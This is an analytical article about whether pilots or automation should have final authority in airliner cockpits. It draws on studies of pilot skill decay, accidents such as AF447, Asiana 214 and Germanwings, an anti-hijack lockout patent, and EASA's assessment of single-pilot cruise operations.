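As part of Optimate, Airbus is exploring a "virtual flight assistant" for the cockpit that would interpret controllers' instructions and help with communication on the ground. Airbus also lists generative AI and AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks, among the technologies it is considering for aircraft. It has not published test results for the assistant or said that a language model would fly the aircraft. EASA included large language models among the emerging technologies for discussion at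 its September 2026 AI conference.

The FAA's roadmap says that AI "cannot be a copilot", although it can perform autopilot functions. The agency is concerned with responsibility, which remains with people and companies.

Runtime assurance would offer limited help if an assistant misunderstood an instruction. Suppose a controller clears an aircraft to 6,000 feet and the assistant enters 5,000. Both altitudes may be well above the terrain, so a height monitor would let the aircraft descend, possibly towards another aircraft. To catch the mistake, the pilots would have to compare the selected altitude with what they heard, or the controller would have to compare it with the clearance.

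## Should the pilots keep the last word?

Pilots should keep the last word in most situations, at least for now. Crews correct many faults that never become accidents, and no existing system can do this as broadly. But people are poor at watching a reliable machine for hours, and some crews have crashed aircraft that were working properly. The strongest case for overruling a pilot is a deliberate attack on the aircraft, but a system that locked pilots out would add a new danger to every other flight.

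### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where designers had automated the tasks they understood and left people to monitor the process and take over when something went wrong. She saw several problems with this:

- Even motivated people cannot watch closely for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens.
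- Operators who rarely control the process by hand lose the skill, and they have to take over when something is already wrong.
- Someone who has only been watching needs time to understand the situation. In some plants, operators arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.
- If a computer makes decisions faster and from more data than a person can, the person cannot check them as they happen.

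Bainbridge concluded that operators of the most reliable automation may need the most training, because they get the least practice. Airline pilots have a similar job on a long flight, although they also talk to controllers, manage fuel and plan ahead, which keeps them more involved than someone who only watches a dial.

### How much skill do pilots lose?

*Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*, a 2013 report by a working group from the FAA and the aviation industry, reviewed 26 accidents, 20 major incidents, 734 voluntary reports and observers' records from more than 9,000 ordinary flights. According to an Associated Press report on a 2011 draft, pilots had trouble flying by hand or made mistakes with the automation in more than 60% of the accidents and 30% of the major incidents. These figures show how crews contribute to accidents, but they don't measure how often crews make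 such mistakes on flights that end safely.

Simulator studies show more clearly which skills fade. NASA psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different parts of the automation switched off. The pilots could still control the aircraft and scan the instruments fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments.

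Pilots' hand-flying also gets worse without practice. Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann (2016) asked 126 airline pilots to fly an approach by hand, without a flight director. Those with more recent practice flew clearly better, and long-haul pilots, who make few landings each month, generally flew less accurately than short-haul pilots.

Surprise is another difficulty. In a 2013 study, Casner and colleagues tested 18 Boeing 747 pilots on a stall, windshear and an engine failure. The pilots responded well when the events came as they did in routine training, but their responses varied much more and were often less appropriate when the same events came unexpectedly.

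All of these samples except Haslbeck and Hoermann's are small, and a simulator cannot reproduce real danger. But the results suggest that airlines could address the problem fairly cheaply by having pilots fly by hand more often, as the FAA urged in January 2013, and by training them for failures they are not expecting. Practising only the physical side of flying would miss the skills that Casner found weakest.

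### Air France 447

Air France flight 447 was lost in 2009 after ice blocked its airspeed probes and the autopilot disconnected at a cruising altitude of 35,000 feet. The captain was resting, so the two co-pilots at the controls suddenly had to take over.

| Time after disconnection | What happened |
|---|---|
| First few seconds | One co-pilot takes over by hand and pulls the nose up |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts to sound, and continues for 54 seconds |
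| About 1 minute | The aircraft reaches almost 38,000 feet, and the speed displays are working again |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns, with the aircraft stalled and falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

The aircraft would have kept flying safely if the co-pilots had left the pitch and thrust roughly where they were. Neither had trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings.

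The stall warning also became misleading. It stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers then treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid. When the co-pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

Other crews had coped with similar faults. French investigators studied 13 flights on which an A330 or A340 had temporarily lost reliable airspeed readings. All the crews kept control and, apart from deliberate descents, stayed within about 1,000 feet of their altitude.

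Giving the autopilot more authority would not have prevented the accident, because the autopilot had lost the data it needed. Avoiding the handover to the pilots would have helped more, and Airbus' backup speed can now prevent such a handover after some failures of this kind.

### Asiana 214

The crew of Asiana Airlines flight 214 did not realise they had taken over control of the speed. On 6 July 2013, their Boeing 777 was approaching San Francisco in clear weather with 307 people on board. The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was new to the 777, with an instructor beside him. The glide slope transmitter was out of service, so he had to judge the descent by eye, helped by lights beside the runway.

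1. The aircraft was too high. At about 1,600 feet, the captain selected flight level change mode to descend faster. The selected altitude was 3,000 feet, ready for a go-around, so the system started to climb.
2. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrust into hold mode, in which it leaves the levers alone and does not control the speed.
3. The captain thought the autothrust was still maintaining the speed, which fell from a target of 137 knots to about 103. At the same angle of attack, a wing produces only 57% as much lift at 103 knots as at 137.
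4. The crew tried to go around from below 100 feet, but the tail hit the sea wall in front of the runway. Three passengers died.

The 777 can add thrust automatically when it flies too slowly, but not in hold mode. The NTSB blamed the crew for mismanaging the approach and monitoring the speed poorly. It said the complexity of the automation and gaps in Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training also contributed.

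A third pilot, sitting behind the other two, warned several times that the aircraft was descending too fast. More people in the cockpit do not guarantee that someone will notice the right problem in time. The crew had full authority to add thrust throughout, so a rule about who has the last word would not have helped, though low-speed protection that worked in every mode probably would have.

### The faults that crews correct

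The 2013 working group also found that pilots often reduce risks that the rest of the aviation system has not removed. Its data suggest that crews deal with an aircraft malfunction on about one flight in five.

NASA researchers led by Jon Holbrook used that figure in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019). Between 2007 and 2016, jet airliners made about 244 million flights and had 388 accidents. If crews handled a malfunction on 20% of the flights, they did so about 49 million times. If human error caused 80% of the accidents, it caused about 310. On those assumptions, crews handled about 157,000 malfunctions for every accident caused by human error.

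The ratio shows how much of pilots' work accident statistics leave out. Investigators study a crash for years, but when a crew resets a faulty computer and lands normally, the only record may be a line in the maintenance log. The ratio doesn't show how many accidents pilots prevent, because most of those malfunctions were minor and few would have caused a crash if the crew had done nothing.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 million flights include 10,000 faults that would each cause a crash unless someone intervened correctly. Crews fail to deal with two of these faults and also crash eight aircraft that have no fault.

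| Who deals with the faults | Faults handled | Crashes from faults | Crashes of sound aircraft | Total crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 9,998 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| System that handles 99% | 9,900 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| System that handles 99.9% | 9,990 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Pilots contribute to all ten crashes in the first row, but we can't judge from accidents alone whether removing pilots would make flying safer. Even a system that never crashed a sound aircraft would have to handle 99.9% of the faults, including faults its designers had not thought of, to match the pilots.

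In November 2010, an engine on a Qantas A380 burst after takeoff from Singapore and damaged many other systems. The crew, which happened to include five pilots, spent about 50 minutes working through fault messages before landing safely with 469 people on board. Designers had not planned for that combination of failures. Two years earlier, on Qantas 72, the captain had corrected errors made by the flight computers.

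This evidence supports preserving pilots' ability to correct the automation. It is a weaker argument against narrow functions that act when a crew has failed to respond and that a pilot can still cancel, such as the F-16's ground collision avoidance system.

### When a pilot is the danger

Pilot authority does not protect against a pilot who wants to crash. In 2015, the Germanwings co-pilot needed only to lock the cockpit door and turn the altitude knob. In November 2013, the captain of a LAM Mozambique Embraer 190 had also locked the other pilot out and selected an altitude below the ground, and the crash killed all 33 people on board.

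The most recent case ended differently. On 30 September 2026, the co-pilot of a flydubai flight from Dubai to Tel Aviv allegedly attacked the captain with the cockpit's emergency axe. Prosecutors in the United Arab Emirates say that he planned to crash the aircraft into the passenger terminal at Ben Gurion Airport. According to Pavithran (2026), in *flydubai incident*, the prosecutors' account is as follows:

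1. A pilot travelling on board to fly the return trip saw the cockpit door opening and closing repeatedly.
2. He used the access code to get in and found the co-pilot attacking the captain.
3. With help from a cabin crew member and several passengers, he restrained the co-pilot and rescued the captain, who had head injuries.
4. The return-flight captain and his own co-pilot took control and landed at Tabuk, in Saudi Arabia.

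Passengers described a rapid descent, according to The Irish Times' *A pilot brawl, then a rapid descent* (2026). Prosecutors are still looking for possible accomplices. Fortune's *FlyDubai co-pilot used cockpit’s crash axe to try seizing control of flight* (2026) reported that Oman had earlier barred the co-pilot from flying because of concerns about extremist views.

The return crew could help only because they got through the cockpit door and the controls still worked. On the Germanwings flight, the door kept the captain out. A system that had locked the flydubai controls when the attack began would also have locked out the two pilots who landed the aircraft.

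### An autopilot that nobody on board can switch off

Boeing obtained a US patent for such a system in November 2006. *System and method for automatically controlling a path of travel of a vehicle* was a response to hijacking, and describes an automatic control system that takes over when the cockpit is no longer secure:

1. Someone on board activates the system, or it activates automatically, for example when sensors detect force on the cockpit door. People on the ground could also activate it by radio.
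2. It disconnects the cockpit controls. Its power supply bypasses the switches and circuit breakers that people on board can reach.
3. It follows commands stored on the aircraft or sent from the ground, and can land at a suitable airport.

Boeing does not appear to have put the system on an airliner. The system would conflict with the US rule that each pilot must have a quick way to disengage the autopilot, so regulators would have to change the rule or make an exception.

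The design works best against a hijacker who has to break into the cockpit. A pilot who intends to crash is already inside, so he will not press the switch and need not force the door. In that case, the system would have to recognise the attack from the flight path, or people on the ground would have to activate it. A steep descent with no answer on the radio could mean an attack, but it could also mean the crew is dealing with smoke or a loss of pressure.

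### Control from the ground

The idea of flying an airliner remotely in an emergency is older than the patent. Two weeks after the 11 September 2001 attacks, President George W. Bush suggested that controllers might one day be able to land a distressed aircraft by remote control. After the Germanwings crash, Klaus-Dieter Scheurle, the head of Germany's air traffic control company, proposed studying a similar system.

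A person on the ground could at least consider what the crew had said and done. But they would need a reliable radio link, accurate information about the aircraft's condition and the legal authority to overrule its captain. On the Germanwings flight, they would have had about ten minutes to recognise the danger and act.

The link would also give attackers a new way to take control of aircraft. Someone who stole the codes for a remote control system might reach many aircraft at once, whereas an attacker in the cockpit threatens only one. Encryption and separate approval from two people would reduce the risk, but the system would still have to work quickly in an emergency. If it rejected any command it could not verify, attackers could disable it by jamming the link. If the aircraft then followed a route stored on board, it might need satellite navigation, which attackers can also disrupt.

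### Rare attacks and false activations

A lockout is hard to justify because deliberate crashes are rare. Suppose that without a lockout there would be one deliberate crash of a jet airliner every five years, and that a lockout would prevent all of them. The table shows how often the lockout could activate by mistake if the world's jets fly 70 million hours a year.

| False activations | Number in five years | The lockout causes more crashes than it prevents if |
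|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million hours | 35 | More than 1 in 35 false activations end in a crash |
| 1 in 100 million hours | 3.5 | More than 1 in 3.5 end in a crash |
| 1 in a billion hours | 0.35 | It could not do so through false activations alone |

The comparison favours the lockout because it assumes that the system stops every attack. If the system stopped only half, the numbers in the last column would become 1 in 70 and 1 in 7. The comparison also leaves out cyberattacks, whose probability engineers cannot calculate from component failure rates because attackers look for weaknesses and try again.

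A false activation would be most dangerous if its cause also produced another fault. For example, false air data could make a normal flight look like an attack and also mislead the autopilot that had just taken over. The crew would be the obvious people to correct the error, but the lockout would prevent them from doing so.

Letting pilots cancel the system would avoid much of this danger, but an attacker at the controls could cancel it too. The aircraft cannot reliably distinguish a pilot with bad intentions from one responding to an emergency its software does not recognise. Letting pilots cancel the system is safer if attacks are very rare and crews often correct faults.

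### What changed after Germanwings

Regulators chose to reduce the chance that a dangerous pilot would be alone in the cockpit. Three days after the crash, EASA recommended that airlines always keep at least two people there, so a flight attendant would come in when one pilot left. US airlines already did this. In 2016, EASA let airlines decide whether to keep the practice after assessing their own risks, and Lufthansa's group dropped it in 2017.

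A second person in the cockpit can open the door to let the other pilot back in, and might discourage an attack. But the rule also requires opening the door more often and gives more people access to the cockpit. The rule would have made no difference on the flydubai flight, where the captain was in his seat when the alleged attack began.

EU rules that took effect in February 2021 require airlines to assess pilots' psychological fitness before those pilots start flying for them, and to give pilots access to a peer support programme. The rules also introduced random alcohol tests. Pilots can still become ill years after the assessment, and may hide an illness if they expect to lose their licence over it. Peer support is meant to make it easier to ask for help, and unlike a lockout, it cannot interfere with a healthy crew.

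After the flydubai attack, Israel tightened its cockpit checks, according to *Personal & Karriere*, a column on the German aviation site airliners.de.

### Could one pilot fly while the other sleeps?

Some manufacturers want to reduce the number of pilots needed on long flights. In extended minimum-crew operations, two pilots would take off and land together, but each could fly alone for part of the cruise while the other slept. In full single-pilot operations, nobody else on board could take over.

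European airlines already allow a pilot to nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes while the other flies. The new proposal would let one pilot fly alone for up to two and a half hours while the other rests, possibly outside the cockpit.

EASA commissioned a study of both ideas, led by the Dutch aerospace centre NLR. The main report is Zon and Roelen (2025), *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*. The researchers reviewed earlier work, interviewed people in the industry, surveyed pilots and ran two simulator experiments. They then considered how having one pilot at the controls would change a range of situations, such as an engine failure or a sick passenger.

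| Hazard | What the researchers found | Possible remedy | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lone pilot collapses | In an earlier simulation, a colleague noticed subtle signs after 90 seconds on average | Cabin crew check every 15 minutes | An average wait of 7.5 minutes, and cargo flights may have no cabin crew |
| The lone pilot gets sleepy | Four of five crews reported high fatigue | Cameras that track the eyes | Sunglasses and changing light may affect them |
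| The other pilot has just woken up | Grogginess can last up to 35 minutes | A fixed recovery period | Pilots may ignore it in an emergency |
| Nobody checks the pilot's decisions | Some pilots chose unsuitable airports | Software that checks routine tasks | It cannot check every decision |
| The lone pilot needs the toilet | People go a little over two hours between visits on average | Shorter periods alone | Less sleep for the other pilot |

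A sudden loss of cabin pressure would be especially difficult. At 35,000 feet, the sleeping pilot might have only 15 seconds to wake up, understand what had happened and put on a mask. The researchers expected the aircraft to start the descent automatically, but they could not say whether a sleeping pilot would get the mask on in time.

### How often do pilots become incapacitated?

Estimates of how often pilots become incapacitated depend heavily on the definition. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, cite a rate of 0.45 medical incapacitations per 10 million flight hours. In a survey, however, pilots reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice in every 1,000 hours, about 44,000 times as often. The survey did not define the term, and the answers probably include pilots who were just very tired.

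Having a second pilot makes a large difference when one pilot collapses. US accident data from the 1980s include 51 incapacitations on scheduled airline flights, and the other pilot landed safely every time. On charter and similar flights there were 32 incapacitations and 32 deaths, all on aircraft with one pilot. The comparison is rough, because a lone pilot who recovered and landed may not appear in the data.

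Regulators already let one pilot fly some business jets, including the HondaJet and the Pilatus PC-24. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck explain that the rules accept this partly because fewer people are on board. Emergency autoland reduces the risk of flying those aircraft with one pilot, but it cannot yet replace the second pilot on an airliner, for the same reasons that have kept it off airliners.

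### What happened in the simulators

In *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, Niedermeier and Buch (2025) tested nine crews in an Airbus A350 simulator. Each crew flew two scenarios in which the captain had left the cockpit to rest. In one, a passenger became seriously ill, and in the other, two hydraulic systems failed. The captain came back about two minutes after the other pilot called, but was supposed to take no part in decisions until 15 minutes after the call.

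In eight of the 18 flights, the pilot at the controls started a diversion without waiting for the captain. Four of those crews chose a different airport once the captain was back on duty. In the medical scenario, one pilot chose Lisbon without noticing that the airport had closed. In the hydraulic scenario, another accidentally switched off the autopilot and noticed only because this set off a second alert.

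The 15-minute rule did not work well. In more than half of the flights, the captain started helping too early, and several pilots called the wait artificial. The captains had not really slept, so the flights could not show how well a groggy pilot would perform.

Some of the mistakes might also have happened with two pilots. One captain who had returned to the cockpit also chose Lisbon at first, without noticing that it was closed. Three full crews left reverse thrust out of their landing calculations, concluded that they needed a longer runway, and flew about an hour more to London despite an instruction to land as soon as possible. Niedermeier and Buch had no comparison group with both pilots in the cockpit throughout, so the experiment cannot show how many errors came from flying alone.

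The second experiment, reported in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia”* (Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier, 2025), did let pilots sleep. Its five crews arrived at an A320 simulator at 3 a.m. In two crews, the resting pilot slept for 99 minutes on average and woke on schedule. In the other three, the pilot flying had to wake the resting pilot early because the destination airport had closed. An engine caught fire three minutes later.

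The woken crews dealt with the fire about as quickly as the rested ones. But one of the three woken pilots did not feel fit to help, so the captain had to complete the checklist alone. Three crews are too few to tell whether this was bad luck or a common problem.

### What the study concluded

Zon and Roelen concluded that the researchers could not demonstrate that one pilot in cruise would be as safe as two. In a summary quoted by Gilbert in *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations*, EASA said that equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits.

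The study's experiments were too small to measure how reduced crews would affect accident risk. The researchers also could not judge how well the systems being developed would replace the second pilot, because the manufacturers did not provide details of some of them. But manufacturers have to show that a change is safe, so missing evidence is a good reason for a regulator to wait.

The finding also fits the rest of the evidence. If pilots monitor badly, removing one of them is a poor remedy unless something else does the checking. If a pilot can deliberately crash an airliner while the other is out of the cockpit for a few minutes, leaving one pilot alone for two and a half hours gives far more opportunity to do so.

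### Who wants fewer pilots?

Reuters reported in June 2021 that Airbus and Cathay Pacific were working on long flights with one pilot in the cockpit for much of the cruise, and hoped to start in 2025. Manufacturers argue that highly automated aircraft can maintain the same level of safety. They also have a commercial interest, because airlines would pay more for an aircraft that needed fewer pilots. According to AviTrader (2023), EASA's Andrea Boiardi named the A350 as suitable for solo flying in cruise, and the Boeing 787 and 777X as possible candidates.

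The savings from reduced crews depend on the limits on working hours. Very long flights now carry three or four pilots so they can take turns resting. Zon and Roelen found no sign that EASA planned to relax these limits for reduced crews, and therefore expected no economic benefit. If the limits did change, airlines might plan flights that could reach their destination only if each pilot flew alone for part of the way. Pilots in the A350 experiment worried that such planning would make them reluctant to wake a colleague.

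Pilots' unions oppose smaller crews. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions across Europe, says the industry wants fewer pilots and longer working hours "at zero cost". The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) has joined a campaign for at least two pilots at every stage of flight. The ITF's *Safety Starts With 2* calls reduced crews "cost-cutting sold as innovation" and warns that other aviation jobs could follow.

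The unions want to protect jobs as well as passengers, but neither side's interest shows whether its safety argument is right. The unions can cite the EASA study. The manufacturers' best reply would be to publish test results for the systems that the researchers lacked details about.

The study's advisory group included representatives of Airbus, Dassault, Embraer, airlines, controllers and pilots' organisations. Ferraiuolo (2025) reports in *Final report on stakeholder engagement* that EASA asked the researchers in 2023 to stop promoting their website, and that they stayed away from public conferences because the subject was so sensitive.

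### Developments since the study

In December 2023, EASA published the terms for writing rules on extended minimum-crew operations. The agency paused that work after the study ended in June 2025 and made the question part of its "smart cockpit" research. According to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*, it first wants systems that manage workload, monitor the pilots' health and detect security threats. Airlines would use these systems with two pilots on board, so regulators could learn how well they worked before anyone relied on them.

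FLYER reported that the European Cockpit Association believed single-pilot airliners had stalled for the time being. Dubois wrote in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe* that projects such as Airbus' DragonFly might remain research for years without support from regulators.

Work on the technology continues. In September 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that developers had demonstrated AI cockpit systems in Cologne.

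In a survey for the European Cockpit Association, 76% of 7,200 pilots in 32 countries said they had briefly fallen asleep without meaning to while on duty in the previous month, according to The Brussels Times' *Three-quarters of European pilots report cockpit microsleeps, survey finds* (2026). Tired pilots may have been more likely to answer, so the true share could be lower. Supporters of reduced crews can argue that longer planned sleep during the flight would help. But if pilots fall asleep this often with a colleague beside them, a pilot left alone would need a very dependable system to wake them.
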